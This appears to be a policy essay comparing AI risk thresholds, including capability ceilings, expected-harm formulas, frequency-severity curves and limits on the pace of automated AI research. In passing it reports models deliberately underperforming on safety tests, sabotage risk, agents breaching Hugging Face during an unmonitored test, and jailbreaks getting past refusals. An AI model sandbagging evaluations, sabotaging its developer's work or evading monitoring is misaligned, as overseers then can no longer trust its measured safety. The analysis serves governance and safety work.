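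New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) says California's law inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

These figures are far lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $50 billion of property could meet California's definition of catastrophic and still fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, says that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

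The California definition mainly determines which risks large developers have to assess and disclose. A release that crosses its line is not automatically prohibited. Singer and colleagues describe the approach as "trust but verify," in which companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, and government bodies gain powers to check their claims.

Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 would give similar figures more force. According to the Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the government could block a model that poses an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings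 and let independent evaluators review the models routinely. The Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight, so the proposal was unlikely to pass.

Much would depend on the word "imminently". Officials could easily act against a model that was already helping a group prepare an attack. But suppose a model created a 2% chance each year of an attack that killed 10,000 people. Its expected harm would be 200 deaths a year, four times the bill's figure, yet the attack might never look imminent before it happened.

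A limit on single incidents also doesn't count harm that adds up across incidents. Suppose criminals use AI models in 25 unrelated cyberattacks in one year, and each causes $100 million in damage. The total is $2.5 billion, two and a half times California's figure, but each attack causes only a tenth of that figure. Similarly, 60 attacks that each seriously injured 40 people would injure 2,400 people in total, but none would exceed the limit.

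The definition can even include a model that adds less expected harm than one it excludes. A model with a 1% chance of contributing to one $2 billion incident adds $20 million in expected damage, and a regulator might well call that a material risk of catastrophe. The 25 smaller attacks fall outside the definition, although they do 125 times as much damage.

Officials could close part of this gap by counting related attacks as one incident. If one agent used the same flaw to break into 25 hospitals over a weekend, they could add up the losses from all 25. That would be hard to justify if 25 groups had worked separately with different models. A developer also has a reason to argue that attacks are separate whenever the total approaches the limit, so a statute should specify which connections between attacks make them one incident.

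### The case for ceilings

Years without an attack cannot make up for a pandemic, so a limit has to take effect before the first attack. A ceiling on the model's ability does this. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the decision to release them is the last chance to apply the ceiling.

With a ceiling, people also know when to act. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical, when nobody had yet used it in a real attack. To apply an averaged limit, the company would have needed months of data on harm. Outsiders benefit too. They could compare OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 with promises it had published 16 months earlier and see which ones it had kept only loosely.

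A practical advantage of a ceiling is that each developer can apply it to its own models without first agreeing with others on how to divide a total. However, Google warns that some of its measures reduce risk to society effectively only if all relevant developers adopt similar protection.

In a 2025 white paper for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, Newman, Raman and three co-authors recommended a firmer kind of ceiling. Their "intolerable risk thresholds" are levels at which a severe risk would be unacceptable unless the developer adequately mitigated it. They wanted the thresholds to include margins of safety for uncertainty, and to be set with help from governments, academics and civil society. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) added that a company's response plan has to include the option of refusing to release a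 model.

Their proposal covers eight categories of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, persuasion and manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination, and socioeconomic disruption. A ceiling suits the first two well but discrimination less well, because that harm builds up over many individual decisions.

### Models just below the line

If the rules change abruptly at a ceiling, a model just below it can end up doing more harm than one just above it. Suppose a developer has to add safeguards to any model that would otherwise cause at least 100 expected deaths a year, and the safeguards prevent 90% of the harm. A model that would cause 101 expected deaths without safeguards causes about 10 with them, while a slightly weaker model that needs no safeguards causes 99, nearly ten times as many.

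The Hugging Face breach illustrates the same problem, since the Critical level offered no protection against a model that OpenAI had placed below it. Astra was the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model without that label. OpenAI was not monitoring that model during the test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

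More levels would make each step smaller. OpenAI's first framework had four, but the company removed Low and Medium in 2025 because they had played no practical part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay on the revision, argues that the removed levels had helped readers think of a model's danger on a continuous scale. That criticism is fair, but a level is more useful when it also obliges the developer to act. Google's tracked capability levels, introduced in April 2026 for significant risks below its critical levels, come with proportionate safeguards. They cover biological and similar weapons and certain risks from AI research and misalignment, but Google has not yet added one for cyberattacks.

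Since the breach, OpenAI has also begun monitoring training and evaluations that involve tools for every model at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. A developer can therefore keep a ceiling for the most dangerous abilities and gradually increase its precautions as its models approach it.

Another objection is that a company expecting a costly delay if its model crosses the ceiling has a reason to test less thoroughly, interpret ambiguous results generously or release a model tuned to score just below the ceiling. OpenAI also studies whether models might deliberately underperform in safety tests, which could make them look safer than they are even if staff are honest. Newman and colleagues object that Google alone decides how to set its threshold, whether a model has crossed it and what to do next.

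Astra is some evidence against the most cynical version of this objection, since OpenAI applied the stricter label to its own flagship when the grounds for doing so were debatable. But OpenAI had already prepared the safeguards it considered sufficient for release, so the label no longer threatened the launch. A case where the label would have delayed the release by a year would be a better test of the company's honesty.

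Companies can also relieve the pressure by changing the rule. OpenAI (2023) promised to release a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if the score was "high" or lower. Under the 2025 version, the company instead judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That wording may suit complicated cases better, but it gives the company more discretion. Independent evaluators, as in the Berkeley proposal and Anthropic's bill, would help with both problems if they could choose their own tests and publish any disagreement with the company. Setting the limit below the dangerous level would also make a near miss less serious.

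Pachocki has proposed a common ceiling that developers would have less freedom to define. On 22 November 2026 he suggested that they agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can monitor AI behaviour better. A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. He reported transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8, and OpenAI expects more at around 0.68 to 0.7. The Vanguard USA noted no sign that any other developer had agreed.

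Companies would still be tempted to stay just within a limit based on perplexity. Pachocki concedes that developers use different test data, and that letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could fully comply with the limit and work on improving its model's reasoning instead.

### Harm that accumulates

Ceilings also don't cover combinations of models. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of exploiting software flaws. A model that falls short of the threshold alone might exceed it when several copies work together. Developers can address this by testing models in teams, and OpenAI already tries to use the best available supporting software in its evaluations. Developers have less control over teams that an attacker assembles from several companies' models.

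Defenders of ceilings can fairly reply that a rule against catastrophe need not cover every smaller harm. Police investigate ordinary cybercrime, victims can sue, and OpenAI points out that its wider safety work covers many harms below its definition of severe. But police and courts handle cases one at a time, and no one in this arrangement is required to notice that 25 separate losses of $100 million each came from the same advance in AI, or to slow the next release because of them.

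Lowering the ceiling to $100 million would cover each of those attacks, but a single costly breach would then count as a catastrophe, and 250 attacks at $10 million each would still fall below the ceiling. A yearly limit on total damage would include both sets of attacks, but it would require reports of incidents far smaller than California's definition covers and a way to decide how much of each loss an AI model caused.

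## Limits on harm or speed averaged over a period

A yearly limit on total damage is one kind of averaged limit. A regulator could instead divide the harm by the number of users or attempts, and its choice of divisor determines which changes the limit can detect.

### What a limit can average

Harm per year is the simplest average, but it doesn't show how the harm was distributed across attacks. A yearly total of $2.5 billion could come from 25 attacks or from one.

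A regulator can use harm per user, or per query, to compare a popular model with an obscure one, but additional harmless use lowers the figure. Suppose a model has 100 million users in its first year, and 10 people die because someone misused it. In the second year it has 400 million users and 20 people die, so deaths per user have halved even though total deaths have doubled.

Testers often report safeguard failures per attempt, such as the 8.5% of cyber jailbreaks that got past GPT-6 Astra's refusals. This rate doesn't account for the number of attempts. A 1% failure rate over 1,000 attempts lets ten through, while a 0.2% rate over 100,000 attempts lets 200 through. The rate can also mix serious requests with minor ones. If testers try 9,900 fraud prompts, of which 0.5% succeed, and 100 weapons prompts, of which 50% succeed, the overall failure rate is about 1%.

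A limit on speed averages the pace of AI progress over several months. Some averaging is unavoidable because models improve in jumps, with each release. But the average doesn't show how capable the models were at the start or which abilities improved.

### The expected-harm model

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out a way to calculate the yearly harm that AI adds through deliberate misuse. They split misuse into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and use the same formula for each:

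expected harm per year = N × P × h

The expected annual harm from a pathway is N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The total effect of AI is the difference between this figure in a world with AI and in a world without it, added up across all pathways.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $5 million. That is 20 successes and $100 million a year. With AI they make 1,250 attempts and 3.2% succeed, so there are 40 successes and the cost rises by $100 million to $200 million a year. Of the 20 extra successes, 12 come from the higher success rate on the original 1,000 attempts and eight from the 250 new ones. Safeguards that only kept newcomers away would leave more than half of the added harm in place.

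In the last step, Anterola and colleagues adjust for the type of release by multiplying the added harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a public API (an interface to the developer's servers that anyone can use), 2 for open weights, and between 0.001 and 0.09 for a service limited to vetted customers. The factor for vetted customers depends on the attacker, since a state agency can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than a petty criminal can. If the $100 million in the example is the figure for a public API, an open-weight release would add $200 million in harm.

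### What the calculation gives for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They divide that sum among ten pathways and estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add to each through a public API. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of damage per success, which comes to $80 billion. They assume that AI leads to 20% more attempts and that 12% of the new ones succeed, which adds $19.2 billion. The table groups their results.

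| Type of attack | Harm without AI, $ billion a year | Added by AI, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and common malware | 120 | 26.4 |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against small firms | 140 | 23.25 |
| Ransomware and data theft at large companies | 150 | 18.0 |
| Zero-day and supply-chain attacks | 60 | 0.24 |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure or whole countries | 30 | 0.01 |
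| Total | 500 | 67.9 |

The last two kinds of attack add little because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI would mostly lead less skilled people to attempt them, nearly all of whom would fail.

The total depends heavily on the type of release. It doubles to $135.8 billion for open weights and falls to $39.3 billion for a public API with safety filters. It is $0.32 billion for release to vetted customers and less than $0.01 billion for use inside the company. Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion a year. To get below that figure, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API gives them. They took the $1 billion from California's statute, which applies it to a single incident, and they acknowledge that a yearly total above it doesn't mean that any one attack would be catastrophic.

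Few of the inputs are measurements. The $500 billion figure comes from outside research, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% success rate for attacks on large companies comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in six of ten runs. Anterola and colleagues supplied the rest as provisional assumptions, including the numbers of attempts, the other success rates and the exposure factors. They also chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion. They call the results illustrative and say nobody should base a release decision on them without independent validation.

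Some of these assumptions greatly affect the estimates. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the success rate against large companies by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. With the lower rate, the added harm in that row would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders. If AI-assisted defence prevented half of the added harm in the first two rows, the total would drop to $43.1 billion.

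Another choice lowers the total, because the calibration counts harm only from new attempts, while the general formula also includes better results for existing attackers. In the invented example, counting only new attempts would capture eight of the 20 extra successes, or $40 million of the $100 million. If existing phishers also reached the 12% success rate, AI would add $35.2 billion through phishing instead of $19.2 billion.

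Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about public API access, where added harm exceeds $1 billion even if they start from the lowest estimate of cybercrime. But much weaker models would also exceed that amount. They estimate that a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm, because they leave the phishing and fraud assumptions unchanged. A $1 billion yearly limit would therefore not distinguish Mythos Preview from models that nobody considers exceptional at hacking.

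### The minimum threshold for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold, which is a ceiling on capability and doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards if a model ever completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Every model would get the same budget of 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and the same supporting software. The budget has to be fixed because models get further with more tokens. Increasing it from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%.

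No model completed the attack before April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished two of ten runs, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished six. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High capability and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so Mythos Preview triggered no requirement under it, even though it was the stronger model. The proposed minimum would have applied to both models.

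Anterola and colleagues want to prevent one lucky run from triggering the threshold, so they would require the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an estimated success rate, to be above zero. This doesn't work, because any success puts the lower end above zero. One success in ten runs gives about 0.25%. The number of runs also affects how strict the test is. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 10% chance of triggering the threshold in ten runs and a 63% chance in 100. Requiring a lower end above 2% would fix the first problem, since triggering the threshold in ten runs would then take at least two successes. Anterola and colleagues avoided such a figure because someone would have to justify it.

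They also suggest higher thresholds for models that find software flaws on their own and for models that can break into hardened targets from start to finish. AI agents had already passed the first threshold in open-source software, where one system found 203 confirmed zero-day flaws.

### Why biology gets no number

The same formula needs three numbers for biological weapons, and none can be reliably estimated from past attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that N is effectively zero. Nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the harm per success is hypothetical. If Anterola and colleagues get a cyber estimate wrong, researchers can eventually correct it using breach reports, but no comparable data exist for biology.

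They instead break a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of passing each one. At present AI helps most with stages that depend on information, but the main obstacles are obtaining materials, preparing the agent and delivering it, which take physical access and practical skill. Because the chances multiply, help matters most at the stages attackers usually fail. Perfect advice on a stage they already pass 80% of the time raises their overall chance by only a quarter, while removing an obstacle they get past 1% of the time could raise it a hundredfold.

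This is only partly reassuring. Attackers may have several ways to obtain materials or deliver an agent, so a single low estimate for either stage can understate the danger. Laboratory automation and biological design tools are also reducing the practical obstacles.

Existing tests mostly measure planning and laboratory knowledge. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole chain, that several companies accept, and that still leaves room for models to improve. Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as people without it. With Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below Anthropic's warning level of 2. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise.

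Anterola and colleagues describe the threshold they would like to use. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, with ranges, and a computer would combine these estimates in many simulated scenarios. The threshold would be met if AI doubled the chance of a successful attack in at least a tenth of the scenarios, provided the help came at the practical stages. They cannot use this threshold yet because experts have not produced the estimates in a form that several companies accept.

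### Two risks with the same average

Any limit on average harm treats frequent smaller attacks and a rare catastrophe the same when their expected annual harm is equal, and better data would not change this. In the invented example, AI adds 20 successful attacks a year at $5 million each, for a total of $100 million. Suppose another AI model adds no ordinary attacks but creates a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a single attack that does $100 billion of damage. Its expected harm is 0.001 × $100 billion, which is also $100 million a year. A limit of $90 million would block both models, and a limit of $110 million would allow both.

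Over ten years, the first model would cause about $1 billion of damage. The second would have a 99% chance of causing none and a 1% chance of causing $100 billion. Victims, insurers and governments can plan for a steady $100 million a year much more easily than for a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage.

The first risk would also be easier for a regulator to detect. It would probably show up in one year's records, because a rise from 20 successes to 40 is far larger than the usual random variation. The records would show no sign of the second risk in almost any period a regulator could observe. It would take about 3,000 years without an attack to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below one in 1,000. The second model would therefore almost certainly pass an averaged limit based on recorded harm.

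### Limits that combine frequency and severity

A frequency-severity curve shows how many events of at least a given size to expect each year. Risk engineers call it an F–N curve when they measure size in deaths. The next table gives four points on each model's curve, along with an invented limit.

| Damage of at least | Frequent attacks, extra events a year | Rare disaster, extra events a year | Example limit, events a year |
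|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20 | 0.001 | 50 |
| $5 million | 20 | 0.001 | 25 |
| $1 billion | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| $100 billion | 0 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

The model that adds frequent attacks stays within the limit at every size, but the model that risks a disaster exceeds it by a factor of 100 in the last row. The average doesn't show this difference because expected harm is the area under the whole curve, which is $100 million for both models.

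To distinguish the two models, the limit on frequency has to fall steeply enough as damage rises. If a regulator allows a tenth as many events for each tenfold rise in damage, frequency multiplied by damage is the same all along the limit, and the two models again come out equal. If the regulator instead allows only a hundredth as many events for each tenfold rise, and sets the limit so that the frequent attacks just meet it, a $100 billion event is permitted once in 20 million years. The second model would exceed that limit by a factor of 20,000. How steep to make the limit is an ethical choice about how much worse one great disaster is than many small losses with the same total.

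The cyber calibration shows that an average can almost completely hide rare events. Its assumptions imply that Mythos Preview, released through a public API, would add an attack costing $3 billion or more about once every 380 years. Such attacks account for less than 0.02% of the $67.9 billion, so even a tenfold change in their frequency would barely change the total. On a frequency-severity curve, they would have their own point and limit. However, the estimate of once every 380 years also rests on assumptions, and using a curve doesn't improve them. Evidence is scarcest for the largest events, so that is where a developer has the most room to choose a low estimate.

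A sensible regulator might therefore estimate the curve only where there are enough incident records to do so, and use a ceiling on capability to guard against the largest events.

### Speed limits for automated AI research

Developers already use averages over time for one dangerous capability, AI that automates AI research. Such AI could make progress too fast for safety testing and defences to keep up. No single kind of attack leads to this harm, so they measure the pace of progress instead of expected damage.

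Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, sets a threshold that a company reaches if its models replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that it makes as much progress in one year as it normally would in two. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace would mean an improvement of about 81-fold (nine times nine). The acceleration counts only if automation plausibly caused much of it and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

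Anthropic has had trouble settling the wording. Version 3.0, in February, referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities. The two differ because doubling research effort may produce much less than double the progress.

The July version narrowed the threshold. Earlier wording compared progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Progress must now also be twice the fastest extended pace that Anthropic has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace but AI tools prevented the slowdown, it would be twice as fast as it would otherwise have been. This might have counted under the earlier wording, but Anthropic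 now says that it does not, because the pace could stay constant.

That is reasonable if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, and past rates are easier to check than a guess about a world without AI tools. However, a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without reaching this part of the threshold.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model can reach the Critical level for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and if that pace is sustainable "for several months". OpenAI's example is an advance like the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks. Google's version from September 2025 refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", with no figure or period.

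The two numerical thresholds correspond to the same amount of extra progress only if "several months" means three and the two companies' baseline rates are the same. Twice the normal pace for a year yields one extra year of progress. Five times the normal pace for three months yields 15 months of progress in three, also one extra year. If "several months" means six, OpenAI's threshold corresponds to two extra years.

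These averages serve a different purpose from those for workplace chemicals, because a slow quarter doesn't undo the capabilities gained in a fast one. Averaging progress mainly keeps one impressive release from being mistaken for a lasting trend, but it also delays action. If OpenAI waited three months to confirm a fivefold speed-up, it would by then have made as much progress as it used to make in 15 months. Anthropic can act sooner because its threshold also covers acceleration that it expects but has not yet observed.

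### A test for a break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose a test that outsiders could apply to any company. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A tester takes a company's newest leading model and an earlier one from at least three months before, and divides the gain in score by the time between them:

pace = (new score − earlier score) ÷ time between releases

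The threshold applies if this pace is at least five times the company's baseline pace. The baseline has to come from a fixed period. If a company doubled its pace every year and the tester compared each year's pace with the previous year's, the ratio would stay at two, even though the pace would be eight times the original after three years.

For Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues used scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161, up from 145 for Opus 4.5 about 134 days earlier, a pace of 43.6 points a year. The baseline pace, measured between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 16.4 points a year. The pace for Mythos Preview was therefore 2.7 times the baseline, well short of five times. The ratio rises to 3.3 if Mythos Preview is compared with Opus 4.6, which came out only 61 days before it.

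The baseline in this calculation rests on only two models, and Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, so both ratios are approximate, but it would take a large error to reach five. Progress at 2.7 times the baseline is already faster than the doubling in Anthropic's policy. Over 134 days it adds about seven months of progress, compared with the full extra year that Anthropic's threshold implies. If this pace continued for a year, it would far exceed Anthropic's threshold but stay below the fivefold limit.

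Anterola and colleagues treat the thresholds as equivalent by matching them on total extra progress, but their test measures only speed. A company that worked at four times its normal pace for two years would gain six extra years of progress without crossing a threshold. A limit on total extra progress would cover this case. For example, the threshold could apply whenever a company gains more than one extra year of progress within any 12 months.

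Companies could also avoid the threshold by delaying a release. Suppose a new model gains 21 points in three months, which is 5.1 times the baseline in the Mythos calculation. If the company releases the model two weeks later, the ratio falls to 4.4. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date training finished, but companies don't always publish that date, so they suggest outside audits.

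The test cannot show why progress sped up. A company that suddenly bought far more computing power might cross the threshold with no help from AI researchers. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress makes other risks arrive sooner, whatever its cause. They also note that the measured gain came before the new model was available to help with research, so the next gain may be larger.

### What developers have found

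In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross an older threshold, AI R&D-4, which concerned fully automating entry-level AI research. It said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In response, Anthropic published a report for every leading model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, covering the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. This precaution is useful because it doesn't depend on proving that a model has crossed the threshold.

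OpenAI's assessments of self-improvement have had less outside scrutiny. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique published on a discussion forum, points out that the GPT-5.5 system card (OpenAI's safety report on the model) named outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. The critique argues that independent bodies should decide when a model crosses the threshold, since OpenAI has a commercial interest in continuing. The trend test would help a little, because anyone can repeat it with published scores, but only someone with access to the company could tell how much of the progress was due to AI.

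### Tolerable frequencies in nuclear power and aviation

Aviation and nuclear regulators have set numerical limits on the average frequency of disasters. The aviation and UK figures below come from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), and the US and French nuclear figures come from Behrens and Özcan.

| Regulated activity | Event | Limit on average frequency |
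|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | One in a billion per flight hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | One in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactive material | One in a million per reactor-year |
| French nuclear power | Reactor failure | One in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below one in a million |

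The two US nuclear limits are in effect two points on a frequency-severity curve. They allow core damage to be a hundred times as frequent as a large release, which would do far more harm to the public. In the UK, an operator must also keep reducing risk until the cost of any further reduction would be disproportionate to its benefit.

The aviation figure came from the accident record. Serious accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one per billion flight hours for each.

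Only part of this reasoning applies to AI. A regulator could start from the existing rate of fraud or ordinary cybercrime and require new models not to raise it. But there is no past rate of AI-assisted pandemics to start from, and nobody has a complete list of the ways a model could fail.

Engineers can also reach very low failure rates by combining independent parts. If two backup systems each fail once in 1,000 hours for unrelated reasons, both will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. AI safeguards are less independent. An attacker's prompt that gets past a model's refusals may also get past the monitoring system, so multiplying the two failure rates could greatly overstate safety.

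Choosing the unit for a limit is another problem. A hundred reactors that each just met the US limit would together suffer core damage about once a century, and regulators know how many reactors they have licensed. An AI release may have 100 users or 100 million, so a limit per release would apply equally to releases that expose very different numbers of people. Limits on the risk to one person also work badly for global disasters. If AI gave each of the world's eight billion people a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, the UK nuclear standard would class that risk as broadly acceptable. But it adds up to 8,000 expected deaths a year, which could mean a one-in-1,000 chance of eight million deaths in any year.

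These industries' division of responsibility applies better to AI. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies usually decide how much risk is acceptable, weighing it against the technology's benefits, and that companies must then show that they meet the standard. AI developers have mostly done both jobs themselves. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the acceptable level of risk, because the decision involves trading one group's safety against another's benefits.

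They still advise against letting a numerical risk limit decide releases on its own. A limit makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has taken is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, they recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and basing most decisions on those capability thresholds until the estimates improve.

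## From a risk limit to a test result that triggers action

No test of an AI model gives its result in expected deaths, so a developer that wants to apply a risk threshold has to convert that threshold into a test score. Koessler and colleagues describe the first steps. The developer defines the tolerable risk, models the paths from the AI model to harm, and identifies the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit. It then needs a test for that capability and a score at which it must act.

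The ten groups trying to make a biological weapon can serve as an example again. Suppose a regulator allows a release to add no more than 20 expected deaths a year. With ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, the release may raise each group's chance of success by:

20 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 0.002

That is 0.2 percentage points, from 1% to 1.2%. The developer asks experts what a model would have to do to help that much. Suppose they answer that it would have to find the mistakes in a failed laboratory procedure as well as a trained technician does, and that such a model would score 70 out of 100 on a test of this skill. A score of 70 then corresponds to the risk limit, and the developer sets the trigger below 70 to allow for errors in the test.

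A mistake early in this chain affects every later step. If 20 groups try instead of ten, the allowed increase falls to 0.1 percentage points, so a weaker model would reach that limit.

### Choosing a tolerable risk

Regulators in other industries have based limits on the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, copied other regulators, or weighed costs against benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most copy other regulators. Copying offers AI regulators little guidance, because the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Few regulators have weighed costs and benefits systematically. Shipping regulators did, using aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths and measuring benefits by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since it may not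 reflect the value of basic scientific advances.

The level also depends on what the limit covers. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the old total of 90. Similarly, a limit on biological misuse alone should be lower than a limit on all misuse of a model. The period matters too, because a limit on harm within 12 months of release would not count harm from a weapon that took three years to build.

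In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) treat the tolerable risk as a budget that a developer divides among capabilities. A company that concentrates on coding might allocate most of its budget to cyber risk, leaving less for biological risk. They would eventually like every limit to be expressed as probability times severity over a stated period. For now they would accept a numerical probability for a described event, such as a 10% chance a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the limit through a democratic process, and that companies should publish their own until regulators do.

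### From the limit to a capability and a test

Campos and colleagues model the path to harm with two kinds of diagram borrowed from nuclear power and aviation. An event tree starts with an event, such as a criminal group gaining access to a model, and branches into what could follow. A fault tree starts with the harm and works back to its possible causes. Experts then estimate the probability of each step.

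A panel can also help design the test. In one example, it works out which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Those tasks become the test, so a score corresponds to a specific change in risk, which is not true of most AI benchmarks.

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold stricter than necessary, for example if the likely attackers have no access to the model. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues still list this as a problem in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). They argue that developers have trouble justifying why a particular safeguard is strong enough, because capability thresholds often leave out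 attackers and other outside conditions.

Different capabilities can also lead to the same harm. Collman, Rogero and Brewer suggest in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a model could enable someone to engineer a pathogen through practical knowledge of biology, an ability to learn any skill, or skill at long-term planning and delegation. A test of laboratory troubleshooting might detect only the first. The developer can add tests for other paths, but only those it has thought of.

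The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) recommends several tests because one is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biological threshold. The tests would cover generating ideas for a weapon, acquiring materials, designing and formulating the weapon, releasing it, and carrying out biological research autonomously. The Forum says it is still unclear which combination of results should count as crossing the threshold. If a model does very well on four tests and badly on acquiring materials, its average score may put it over the threshold, but a rule that requires a high score on all five would not. A developer that chooses the rule after seeing the scores can therefore choose whether such a model counts as crossing the threshold.

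### Pairing a test score with a safeguard

Campos and colleagues use two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, shows how dangerous a model may be. A key control indicator shows how well the safeguards work. Each level of the risk indicator requires a minimum level of the control indicator, and that minimum depends on the tolerable risk. A developer who has set two of these three values can therefore derive the third.

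The table applies this to the ten groups and the limit of 20 additional deaths a year. The link between scores and uplift is invented, and the last column assumes that safeguards either stop a group from getting any help or do nothing.

| Test score | Increase in each group's chance of success | Added deaths a year without safeguards | Share of groups the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.2 percentage points | 20 | None |
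| 80 | 1 percentage point | 100 | 80% |
| 90 | 2 percentage points | 200 | 90% |
| 95 | 10 percentage points | 1,000 | 98% |

If the best available safeguards stop 90% of groups, the developer can release a model that scores 90 but not one that scores 95. Campos and colleagues say that a developer that cannot meet the required control level must pause development until it can.

Their own example, which they call fictional, uses Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. A model that scores 60% would have to be protected to a specified security level to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. They acknowledge that current methods cannot easily establish such a link.

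Control indicators can measure security against theft or resistance to misuse, for instance by counting the conversations each month that involve a successful jailbreak. For the most capable models, developers would also need positive evidence that the model won't cause harm on its own. In early 2025 Campos and colleagues knew of no method that could give strong assurance of this for large language models.

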